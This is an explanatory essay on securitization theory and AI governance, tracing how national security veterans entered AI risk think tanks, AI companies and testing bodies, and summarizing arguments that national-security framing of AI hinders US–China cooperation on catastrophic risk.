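# National security professionals in AI risk policy and the securitization of AI governance

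## What securitization means and how it applies to AI

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI will cause harm on the scale of mass death or human extinction, through deliberate misuse or because people lose control of it. A small field of researchers, funders, think tanks and advocates works mainly on this risk. Since about 2019, some of them, along with AI companies that share the concern, have hired people from defense, intelligence and security policy. Critics say the hiring pulled the field toward a race with China, toward secrecy, and toward proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI, a large, usually secret, state-led program to build the most advanced systems before a rival does. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper from critics outside the field, alleges a "self-fulfilling prophecy of weakened AI risk thresholds" in its subtitle. Defenders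 say the recruits brought influence and access in government, and skills the field lacked.

Critics often sum up their complaint as "securitization," a term from international relations for the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Ole Wæver, a Danish scholar, developed the idea at a peace research institute in Copenhagen as the Cold War ended, when many of his colleagues wanted to widen "security" to include poverty, migration and the environment. Wæver thought they had skipped the question of what makes something a security problem in the first place. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), he argued that an issue becomes a security problem when elites declare it one. Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde expanded this into a full theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*.

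### The theory, step by step

Securitization starts when a person or body, called the securitizing actor, claims that something of value, called the referent object, faces a threat to its survival that is too urgent for ordinary procedure. *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, quotes the 1998 book's list of such actors, which runs from political leaders and bureaucracies to lobbyists and pressure groups. In the classic case, the referent object is the state, but it can also be a religious community, an industry or a local ecosystem, according to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory. Listeners must already accept that the referent object has a right to survive.

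So far the actor has only made what the theory calls a securitizing move, which an audience can accept or refuse. The audience may be the public or a few ministers, generals or legislators. If it accepts, the actor gains permission for exceptional measures that would otherwise break the rules, such as emergency powers, secrecy, suspended rights or force. The issue then leaves ordinary politics, where people argue in the open, weigh trade-offs and compromise. The textbook chapter uses Covid-19 as its example. In March 2020 Emmanuel Macron declared France "at war" with the virus, and lockdown followed. Sweden's leaders avoided the language of war and appealed to individual responsibility.

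The mechanism comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that some sentences perform actions instead of describing them. Someone who says "I do" at a wedding is getting married. In the same way, this theory treats an official who calls an issue a matter of national security as claiming a right to act, and theorists ask whether the claim worked before asking whether it was true.

*Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin 2024), a forum essay that applies securitization theory to AI, gives a hypothetical example. Country A builds a coal plant near its border with country B, and the smoke kills ten of B's citizens in an average year. Nobody expects B to bomb the plant. But if A fired a missile that killed five people in B, B's government might well bomb the launch site, though the missile killed half as many. In the theory's terms, B's leaders can say that the nation is under attack, B's public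 and generals will accept this almost without argument, and the exceptional measure follows. The public and generals would not accept the same claim about the smoke, so diplomats and environment ministries continue to deal with it.

The example is slightly weaker than it seems, because B has a reason to treat the missile and the smoke differently that does not depend on what anyone says. A missile is evidence about A's intentions, and about the odds of a second missile, in a way that smoke is not. Wæver, drawing on Buzan, observes that environmental harm is generally unintentional, while the field of security developed around contests between opposed wills. Deogin concedes that material facts affect how easily an issue becomes a security matter, but holds that social construction is decisive. The disagreement also applies to AI. An AI accident that no government intended resembles the smoke,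 and a rival state pulling ahead resembles the missile. If Wæver is right about the role of opposed wills, the rival state will usually be easier to present as a security threat, unless people come to see the AI itself as the hostile party, as some warnings already present it.

### What the label leaves open

An issue is securitized when someone portrays it as a danger to survival and the portrayal persuades people. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) is explicit that the label does not settle whether the threat is real. The portrayal may be correct, and many real dangers are never portrayed this way or are portrayed this way without persuading anyone. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, yet only terrorism has brought mass surveillance and war. Showing that American officials have securitized Chinese AI therefore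 does not show that their fear is misplaced. That would take evidence about Chinese capabilities and intentions, which the theory cannot supply. Likewise, the risk of extinction from AI cannot be dismissed just because people who warn of it use the language of survival.

The word "securitization" carries a tone of disapproval that goes back to Wæver, who wanted "less security, more politics" because he thought that security talk gives power to elites and encourages escalation between states. He and his co-authors preferred desecuritization, the return of an issue to ordinary bargaining. But Baele and Thomson report that some later scholars think a genuine emergency may require securitization, and one of them, Floyd, has set out criteria for when it would be morally right. Some writers on climate change want more securitization, to free up resources on the scale of the problem. Anyone who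 objects that a policy securitizes AI therefore still has to explain why that is bad.

### Two things to protect: the nation and humanity

Two technical terms recur in the AI version of the dispute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Model weights are the trained numbers that make up an AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

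National securitization treats the nation as the thing to protect, usually from a rival state. The standard AI example is "Situational Awareness", a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published in June 2024. It argues that superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) "is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". Deogin found that the essay uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, and that only one of its seven uses of "existential" refers unambiguously to the danger that AGI poses to humankind, while three describe a race with China. Aschenbrenner worries most that China or another adversary will steal model weights just before AI begins to improve itself very quickly. The exceptional measure in the essay is a government program that he calls the Project.

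Word counts are a crude measure, and Stephen Clare, replying to Deogin, objected that they miss the point of the essay. Clare reads Aschenbrenner as wanting an American lead to safeguard humanity's future, and as regarding a safety treaty between the great powers as too unstable to rely on. That may well be a fair account of Aschenbrenner's motives, but the theory classifies a text by what it presents to its audience as needing protection, and from whom. By that test, the essay is still a case of national securitization.

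Macrosecuritization is securitization above the level of the state, a concept Buzan and Wæver developed in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). In the AI debate, the thing to protect is normally all of humanity. The best-known example is a single sentence published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. It called for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as other risks on the scale of whole societies. It presents AI itself as the danger and mentions no nation or enemy state. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analyzed 25 texts by US government bodies, technical organizations and news media, and found that most of the technical and scientific ones had this global framing. They class the Center's sentence as a call for exceptional action, but that is a generous reading because the sentence proposes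 no specific measure. They read the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, as describing risks to manage rather than threats to defeat.

A single document can do both. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) has a chapter on why AI is pivotal for national security, with headings on competition between states, terrorism and loss of control over AI. A single policy can also serve both ends. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that if the US government made AI companies guard their model weights to keep them from China, it would also be keeping them from terrorists.

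Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, question the assumption, common among critics of national securitization, that global securitization is safe. They fear that a "global security elite" working within existing hierarchies between states would decide what "humanity" needs and how to protect it. States would also have to coordinate first. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compare the US, the EU and China and conclude that coordination fails because the three govern AI as different kinds of object, even where their official language about safety and risk converges.

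Much AI policy needs no securitization of either kind. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells place this within normal politics, since drug makers and aircraft manufacturers have similar duties. They think a government would probably need securitization before it could register, monitor and control every system above some level of capability. A workable test of whether the security framing has won is therefore whether governments have adopted measures that ordinary politics would not have allowed, with little weight given to rhetoric.

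### Why it could matter who is hired

The theory gives two reasons to care about personnel, and the first is authority. According to the 1998 book, as quoted in Stritzel's *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (2007), some people have power because they are "generally accepted voices of security", and the speaker's standing with the audience is one of the conditions that help a securitizing move succeed. A former intelligence official can tell a Senate committee that stolen model weights endanger the country without having to show they are qualified to speak on the matter, as a machine-learning researcher might have to.

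The other reason for the hiring is the audience. Buzan and Wæver's 2009 article starts from the difficulty of finding audiences for claims made above the level of the state. Humanity has no legislature, so anyone who wants governments to act on a threat to all of humanity has to persuade particular governments, whose security officials are used to hearing about threats to the nation. This explains the hiring even for organizations with no interest in a race. It also shows how the message might change on its way to those officials. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why states so often fail to act on threats to humanity. His dissertation abstract, which appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, lists three influences on the outcome: the stability of the balance of power, the beliefs of political leaders, and "the power and interests of domestic securitizing actors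 over state audiences." A think tank's hiring decisions affect the first two much less than the third.

The theory's founders were inconsistent about authority, however, and Stritzel finds two accounts in their work. In one, the act of speaking creates the speaker's authority, so a bold enough essay can make its writer a recognized voice on security. In the other, authority comes from the speaker's existing position and the surrounding context. A speaker's résumé is important only in the second account, which Stritzel favors. He adds that in real cases it is often hard to tell which audience matters or when it has been persuaded. The AI dispute has the same problem, because the critics have two audiences in mind: the officials whom the recruits address, and the AI risk field itself, which may have absorbed its new colleagues' assumptions.

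Speech may not be the main way issues become securitized. Later scholars argue that routine practices can securitize an issue without any declaration, and Baele and Thomson's examples include shared databases, specialist institutions and the settings of professional meetings. In AI, classification is a likely example. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that people resist security claims that clash with their own experience of working with a technology. If states move advanced AI into classified programs, few outsiders will have that experience, and the claims will meet little resistance.

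Any test of these ideas has to distinguish three groups that critics often count together. The first is national security professionals, called veterans here, who previously worked in defense, intelligence, or government security and foreign policy posts, though not necessarily as soldiers. The second is people who make security arguments without such a career. Aschenbrenner, for example, went from OpenAI to founding an AI investment firm, so the essay that critics cite most often as national securitization was not a veteran's work. The third is AI risk researchers who later moved into security posts.

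Deogin's own list of people "affiliated with the community" in influential positions shows how easily the groups overlap. It includes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had joined the US AI Safety Institute, and Jason Matheny, then chief executive of RAND, a think tank with long ties to the US military. Christiano moved from research into government, though the institute was part of the Commerce Department and his role was only loosely a security post. Matheny fits two of the groups because he had worked on catastrophic risk at Oxford and had also directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Deogin hoped that people like them could bring the case for protecting humanity into government, whereas critics of the hiring describe influence in the opposite direction.

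## Which national security professionals entered AI risk work, and by what routes

Hiring of national security professionals began in earnest in January 2019. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. AI companies followed, mostly from 2024 onward, and hired for a wider range of jobs, several of which have little to do with AI risk. A few more national security professionals went into advocacy or into the government bodies that test AI models.

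### Think tanks

Open Philanthropy gave its reasons in the public notice of the grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected governments to face growing demands to act on AI and wanted them to have good advice. It also shared a worry that Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, had raised in his report *Technology Roulette*: that people in national security and foreign policy put too much faith in technological superiority. Being ahead does nothing to prevent accidents or "emergent effects", Danzig's term for effects of a whole system that no single part would reveal. Open Philanthropy gave arms races and hasty first strikes as examples, and thought that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make such dangers much worse. By its own account, then, Open Philanthropy funded the center to weaken race thinking among officials.

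CSET's job was to analyze technology, brief officials and train people for policy careers. Open Philanthropy profiled eight of its founding staff, and five of them had held security posts in government. Jason Matheny, the founding director, had run the intelligence research agency IARPA. Dewey Murdick had worked there too, and at the Department of Homeland Security. William Hannas had been the main China science and technology analyst at the CIA's open-source branch. Jamie Baker had served in the State Department and on the National Security Council staff before he became chief judge of the military appeals court, and Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy and arms control at the Pentagon. The other three had not held such posts. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing. Ben Buchanan was a Georgetown scholar of cybersecurity and statecraft, and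 Tessa Baker, who ran operations, had been a consultant whose clients included defense agencies.

Matheny had researched catastrophic risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article critical of the race framing. *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), prepared for a House committee, lists his later posts at IARPA, CSET, the White House, where he led policy on technology and national security, and RAND, where he took the top job in July 2022. He therefore moved from risk research into security work before the AI risk field hired him as a security veteran. Open Philanthropy valued what it saw as his unusual attention to the risks of new technology, and it concluded from asking defense and intelligence leaders about him that they respected him. In securitization theory's terms, it picked a speaker whom the audience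 already accepted.

Open Philanthropy also wrote that it feared CSET might bring on regulation too early by drawing attention to the link between security and AI, and that it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the White House in March 2021, and that August the foundation gave CSET another $38.92 million. Once he was at RAND, the foundation began giving there too and let him decide how to spend the money. With the first RAND gift, it included a sentence praising his work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House.

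Most of the RAND gifts appear in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* or in notices linked from it. The May 2025 gift appears in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* from Good Ventures, Moskovitz's own foundation. The last gift, which is also the second largest, appears in *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026) on Longterm Wiki, an aggregator that copies the funder's database.

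| Recipient | Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million | Launch, over five years |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million | Support for the center |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.92 million | General support over three years, particularly for work on security and AI |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training program; research fund |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | The same, plus RAND's graduate school and a new center for China studies |
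| RAND | 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| RAND | 2024 | $2.5 million | Training program and research fund |
| RAND | After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2.5 million | As in October 2023 |
| RAND | September 2025 | $10 million | AI evaluation and testing |

The CSET grants come to just under $102 million. (CSET put the third at $42 million, a little above the funder's figure.) CSET exists because of this money, but RAND does not depend on its grants in the same way. *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*, a 2023 ChinaTalk interview, puts RAND at nearly 2,000 employees and more than $350 million in annual revenue, about eight times the $42 million in grants the table lists for it. RAND already had plenty of veterans. The grants instead paid for some of its work on emerging technology, including some on China.

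Open Philanthropy also funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during the Biden presidency. The fellowship moves people toward government, so fellows count as national security professionals only if they already had careers in that field. Transformer, which traces these funding links, discloses that Open Philanthropy is its own main funder. It also names Matheny, Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, another CSET fellow, among the people behind the Biden administration's chip export controls. All three were in the White House by then.

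### AI companies

Chhabra now heads national security policy at Anthropic, and Sasha Baker, a former colleague on President Biden's National Security Council staff, has the same job at OpenAI. Baker had been acting under secretary of defense for policy. USCC's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026), written for a commission that advises Congress on China, lists his earlier posts as including the CSET fellowship, speechwriter to the secretary of defense, director of strategic planning at the National Security Council, and head of a Brookings Institution project on international order. He was later the White House coordinator for technology and national security, a title Matheny had also held. From 2021 to 2025, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*, he coordinated US strategy for technology competition with China and led policy on export controls.

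In August 2026, Colin Kahl, a Stanford podcast host and former colleague of both Baker and Chhabra, asked them what their jobs involve. In the transcript, the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Baker says she talks to governments about using AI to make their populations safer and about what a bad actor might do with it. Chhabra says he prepares policymakers for what is coming in AI and tries to get the best possible technology into their hands for national security purposes. Both hold policy jobs that include something close to selling.

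OpenAI has a sales team separate from its national security policy team. In the job notice *Head of Government Cyber Integration*, it sought someone to help agencies adopt its products. In *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead*, it sought someone to report to the head of national security policy and deal with officials who test models. The two teams are less separate at senior levels than they appear in the job notices.

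Two more Anthropic hires do policy work. Michael Sellitto, its head of geopolitics and security, was a director for cybersecurity policy at the National Security Council from 2015 to 2018, according to his SCAI conference biography. James Baker, who is not the judge at CSET, joined in May 2026 as "strategist-in-residence". He had led the Office of Net Assessment, often called the Pentagon's think tank, from 2015 until the Trump administration temporarily closed it in 2025. Defense One (2026) reported that he would lead analysis of how AI affects American institutions and competition with China. His appointment comes closest of all the company appointments to what critics describe, because he is a former Pentagon strategist whose job is partly to think about the rivalry with China. But Anthropic was not close to the government at the time, and President Trump had ordered federal agencies to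 stop using its technology.

Other veterans handle AI companies' business with the government. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Katrina Mulligan, a defense and intelligence veteran who runs federal partnerships at OpenAI, was preparing projects with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the national laboratories and the defense industry. Joel Meyer, who previously worked at the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Council, runs Anthropic's business with civilian federal agencies. He also sits on the advisory board of CSET, a think tank (CSET, *Joel Meyer*).

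Dan Driscoll is harder to classify. He resigned as Secretary of the Army in September 2026, after 18 months and reported clashes with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and two months later became OpenAI's "senior counselor for national security modernization". Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, quotes Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, who sees a trend of hiring senior officials to strengthen the company's business with government. OpenAI announced that Driscoll would advise on responsible use of AI, with a focus on US allies, and help its teams "understand the operational needs of global national security institutions". A supplier would want to understand those needs, so Lee is probably right about a good part of the job.

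AI companies also hire national security professionals to protect model weights and other secrets from foreign spies. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became OpenAI's global head of corporate security in August 2025. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that OpenAI has also hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. Neither company has named these recruits. The reporting does not indicate that they have a say in what the companies tell governments about China.

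A last group of national security veterans at AI companies sits on governing bodies and does not run departments. In June 2024 OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led both the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command, on its board and its new Safety and Security Committee, as Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024) reported. OpenAI said it wanted protection from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors", according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*. Richard Fontaine may have more influence at Anthropic than his low profile suggests, because he belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to select members of its board. He also runs the Center for a New American Security, the think tank that published Danzig's report. Earlier, he worked at the National Security Council and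 the State Department and advised Senator John McCain.

Fontaine is also one of 11 members of Anthropic's National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, announced on 27 August 2025. Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* lists Roy Blunt, a former senator who sat on the Intelligence Committee; David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA; and Christopher Fonzone, a former general counsel to the Director of National Intelligence. ExecutiveBiz adds Dave Luber, a former cybersecurity director at the NSA, and Jill Hruby, who ran the agency in charge of the US nuclear stockpile. Patrick Shanahan, a former acting secretary of defense, is also a member. Anthropic gave the council the task of deepening partnerships with government and developing standards for national security uses of AI, though Constantin mentions it in the context of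 espionage. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* describes the council as a way to lock in a place in a well-funded market, which is compatible with its stated task.

### Advocacy and government testing bodies

Mark Beall headed AI policy at the Department of Defense before co-founding Gladstone AI, a consulting firm. In October 2022 the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation commissioned a $250,000 assessment of the risks of advanced AI from the firm. The report came out in March 2024, after conversations with more than 200 officials, experts and AI company workers, and recommended a plan of action against what it called significant national security risks. VentureBeat reported that Beall, who wrote the report with two others, had by then left Gladstone to start a political action committee, Americans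 for AI Safety, with Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican consultant. The committee launched on the day the report came out, though Gladstone said the two were independent.

Beall, a veteran, called for "common sense safeguards" before "an AI 9/11", using a security comparison to support the AI risk field's main demand. His case shows that a veteran need not argue for an AI race. His co-author Edouard Harris is one of the people who make security arguments without having had a security career. Harris had discussed the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about an AI that destroys humanity while pursuing a trivial goal, on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI risk researchers.

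The US AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models and which the government later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, hired from both national security and AI safety research. Adam Russell, its chief vision officer, is an anthropologist who had worked at IARPA and at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Paul Christiano, who came from AI safety research, has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. The foundation cites his government experience under two administrations as a qualification. He will sit on its Safety and Security Committee, where Nakasone, a general before he became a director, had a place from the start.

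Britain's equivalent, now the AI Security Institute, grew out of a government taskforce. In September 2023 the taskforce put Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, on its advisory board, along with Christiano. She was a serving official advising another part of government, which is a looser tie than being hired.

Sorted by career and by the purpose of the job, the names look like this:

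| Name | Post in AI work | Purpose | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | CSET, then RAND | Policy advice | AI risk researcher who took security posts, later a veteran |
| William Hannas, Dewey Murdick, Jamie Baker, Michael Sulmeyer | CSET | Policy advice | Veterans |
| Ben Buchanan | CSET | Policy advice | Security arguments without a security career, until he joined the White House |
| Helen Toner | CSET | Policy advice | AI risk researcher, no government post |
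| Tarun Chhabra, Michael Sellitto, James Baker | Anthropic | Policy | Veterans |
| Sasha Baker | OpenAI | Policy | Veteran |
| Dan Driscoll | OpenAI | Policy and government business | Veteran |
| Katrina Mulligan | OpenAI | Government business | Veteran |
| Joel Meyer | Anthropic | Government business | Veteran |
| Aristedes Mahairas | OpenAI | Counter-espionage | Veteran |
| Paul Nakasone | OpenAI board | Oversight and security | Veteran |
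| Richard Fontaine | Anthropic's trust and advisory council | Oversight and advice | Veteran |
| Cohen, Fonzone, Hruby, Luber, Shanahan | Anthropic's advisory council | Advice and government business | Veterans |
| Roy Blunt | Anthropic's advisory council | Advice and government business | Legislator with an intelligence brief |
| Mark Beall | Gladstone AI, Americans for AI Safety | Advocacy | Veteran |
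| Edouard Harris | Gladstone AI | Policy advice | Security arguments without a security career |
| Adam Russell | US AI Safety Institute | Government testing | Veteran |
| Paul Christiano | US AI Safety Institute, OpenAI Foundation | Government testing, oversight | AI risk researcher who took a government post |

The complaint that recruits taught the AI risk field to think in terms of a race applies to people whose job is to advise or persuade, namely those at CSET and RAND, the companies' policy staff, and Beall. Mulligan and Meyer are more relevant to the charge that AI companies and the military have found a shared commercial interest. Neither criticism fits Mahairas or the unnamed intelligence recruits, though anyone who objects to secrecy in AI development has reason to ask about the drawbacks of these recruits' rules.

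### What nobody has counted

Nobody appears to have published a count of the national security professionals in AI risk work, or of their share of the field's staff. The closest thing is an April 2026 investigation by the magazine Jacobin. According to a summary on the news site Claw Times, it documents more than a dozen hires with security backgrounds at OpenAI between February and late 2024. Mulligan was the first, and Sasha Baker arrived in August. This covers only one company in one year, and without a figure for OpenAI's total hiring in those months, it is unclear whether former officials were becoming a larger share of its staff or the company was simply growing fast.

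Any count of national security professionals in AI risk work depends on how strictly the term is defined. Jacobin's list includes Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz, who came to OpenAI from the government's chip factory subsidy program but had earlier worked in defense research and Pentagon policy. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic named global affairs chief in August 2026, is a harder case. The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* describes a former California judge who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and co-chaired its task force on nuclear proliferation. In the Obama White House, however, he worked on regulation and public safety. He knows national security as well as many veterans of the field do, but a strict definition would exclude him.

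The named cases are also a poor sample, because newspapers write about generals and cabinet officers but seldom about a mid-level analyst who moves from the Defense Intelligence Agency to a think tank. Among the prominent names, at least eight (Matheny, Chhabra, Sasha Baker, Jamie Baker, Sellitto, Meyer, Fontaine and Fonzone) had worked at the National Security Council, far more than came from any branch of the armed forces. The best-documented route into AI policy runs through the White House staff, although critics often speak of the military. Many of the people who took that route already knew each other.

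## The view that national security framing blocks cooperation on AI risk

The most developed criticism of national security thinking in AI policy comes from people who work on catastrophic risk. They argue that no country can protect itself alone from a danger to everyone, so safety depends on the great powers agreeing to hold back. But officials who see a technology as a matter of their country's survival will regard holding back as a way to lose, and may even accept a risk to all of humanity if the alternative is defeat.

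Some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang write that the same reasoning in an AI race could tempt officials to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI because falling behind a rival seems worse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote the passage at length in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

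### Sears's study of ten threats

Most of the historical evidence for this view comes from Nathan Sears's dissertation on why states fail to act on threats to humanity, finished shortly before his death in March 2023. According to the abstract on *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he studied three cases at length: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI (from 2014). Deogin lists seven more that Sears examined: the spread of nuclear weapons, the campaign to prohibit them, nuclear winter (the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause), the ozone hole, global warming, the climate emergency and biodiversity loss.

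Sears counts a case as beginning when someone with "a reasonable claim to speak with legitimacy" calls an issue an existential threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action that offers hope of survival. The case fails if states do not respond strongly enough to reduce or neutralize the danger and make humankind secure. Public alarm and United Nations speeches do not count as success. The great powers have to agree that the threat is real, that it threatens everyone, and that it matters more than their other concerns. Deogin classes the ozone hole, nuclear winter, the spread of nuclear weapons, and biological weapons as successes or partial successes. The plans for international control of atomic energy started well and then failed.

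Sears attributes the difference to how the great powers see the danger. If they think the technology threatens everyone, the natural remedies are mutual restraint and limits on sovereignty, whereas if they think a rival threatens the nation, the natural remedies are military strength and deterrence. Sears writes that efforts to protect humanity fail when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

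Atomic energy is his clearest example. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada called for international action to prevent its destructive use, as did many leading scientists. The following year the US proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. Matthew Rendall, whose own article builds on Sears, writes in his summary of it, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, that President Truman was only half persuaded by such ideas and that Stalin seems never to have considered them. The Soviet Union would not renounce the bomb while the Americans had it, and both governments came to fear losing an arms race more than having one.

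### The same argument about "Situational Awareness"

Deogin is the forum name of Gideon Futerman, who published "Against Aschenbrenner" in July 2024, a month after Aschenbrenner's essay came out. It accuses Aschenbrenner of helping to create the dangerous world he claimed only to describe, by offering the great powers the account that Sears had linked to failure. The evidence includes the tally of "national security" against "humanity" and Aschenbrenner's summary of his position in three principles: that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that "we" must not screw it up. Deogin notes that only the last of these has anything to do with the survival of humanity. Aschenbrenner's conclusion does mention a duty to "all of humanity", but he puts the duty to "the free world" first.

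Deogin grants that Aschenbrenner is not simply a nationalist, since he thinks an American victory would be good for everyone. But liberalism and communism were also supposed to improve the whole world, and the states that championed them in the Cold War behaved much as if they were defending only themselves.

According to Deogin, national security framing would first block an international moratorium on advanced AI and a single shared project, because governments that think they need AI supremacy to survive will not trust one another enough for either. It would also hinder milder measures. Most of the AI risk field's work, such as technical standards, tests of new models and international reports, belongs to ordinary politics, and security officials would come to see it as a distraction from getting ahead. Rendall and colleagues add that racing would encourage secrecy and make it harder for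 the US and China to do safety research together.

There is some evidence that national security framing hinders AI regulation. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), policymakers who conflate AI leadership with national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Its example is Vice President Vance's speech at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, in which he warned of "hostile foreign adversaries" turning AI into a weapon. Politicians certainly make this argument, but it is harder to know how many would have supported regulation without it, since AI companies also had commercial reasons to resist.

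Aschenbrenner answers that a lead would leave time for safety work. If the US were a year or two ahead of China, it could spend six extra months on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Deogin replies that the plan defeats itself, because a government would first have to convince itself that supremacy means survival, and officials who believe that will not give up any of their lead. The US kept building the atomic bomb after Germany's bomb project had failed. In the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, when the US was actually ahead. I would have expected this argument to trouble Aschenbrenner's supporters more than anything else in the essay, because it does not depend on how anyone scores Sears's ten cases.

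Phib, a commenter on Deogin's essay, pointed out that the two sides disagree about how long alignment will take. Aschenbrenner is confident that researchers can solve it, perhaps within months, so he thinks even a short lead would be enough if the government used it. The same lead would be almost worthless to anyone who expects alignment to take many years. The history of the bomb cannot settle this technical disagreement.

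Deogin also argues that Aschenbrenner's own premises support an agreement between the US and China. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be decisive even against a country with nuclear weapons. If China believed that too, it would have a strong reason to attack before the US built it. But both countries would then also have a reason to agree that neither should build it, and that agreement might be easier to reach than one in 1946, when the US already had the bomb and would have had to give it up.

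### Can the AI risk field choose the framing?

Deogin thinks the outcome is still open and that the AI risk field can influence it. Expert communities had some success persuading governments that nuclear winter, the ozone hole and climate change threatened everyone. The atomic scientists of the 1940s tried and failed, but they mostly started campaigning after the Manhattan Project, when their access was already fading. The AI risk field has more money than they did and works on the problem full time. AI companies have also publicly admitted that their products might cause human extinction, so they would find the danger harder to deny than oil companies did. A halt to advanced AI would also disrupt far fewer lives than deep cuts in fossil fuels.

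For these reasons, the essay mainly addresses people who work on AI risk. On this view, how much Aschenbrenner matters depends on whether they support or oppose him.

The comments under the essay suggest that they would not have done either as a group. One commenter, jacobjacob, thought that in 2016 the author of such a piece would plausibly have lost any invitation to speak at the field's conferences, but agreed with many of Aschenbrenner's empirical claims. Seth Herd accepted that Aschenbrenner had ignored alternatives but still thought him more likely to be right about what to do. Another commenter recalled that in 2021 Holden Karnofsky had contrasted a "caution" frame with a "competition" frame and worried that people would overrate competition by default. Karnofsky was then helping to run Open Philanthropy, which had funded CSET partly because of a similar worry.

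The field's efforts did not persuade the White House. Rendall and colleagues report that in September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### What the argument implies about recruits

Sears wrote about states, and Aschenbrenner is not a national security veteran, so their dispute needs a further argument before it becomes an objection to hiring national security professionals. An official at the Pentagon or the CIA works for one country, and much of the job is asking what an adversary might do with a new technology and how to prevent it or do it first. Someone who has spent 20 years on that question may keep asking it at a think tank or an AI company. Protecting the nation then becomes the goal without anyone having decided that it should, and colleagues who want officials in Washington to listen to them start to think the same way.

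Critics inside the field mostly imply, rather than state, that national security framing blocks cooperation. Deogin comes closest to stating it, remarking that the national security establishment easily imagines itself in a race and that scientists who cared about safety lost their influence once that establishment took over the bomb. Both remarks are about institutions taking charge of a technology, not individuals leaving those institutions to join the AI risk field. Deogin is hopeful about individuals such as Matheny, but allows that they might spread the national framing instead. *Careless talk on US-China AI competition*, also from within the field, criticizes ways of talking that support "a conflict-oriented mindset". Rendall and colleagues attribute much of the lobbying for a race to the technology industry.

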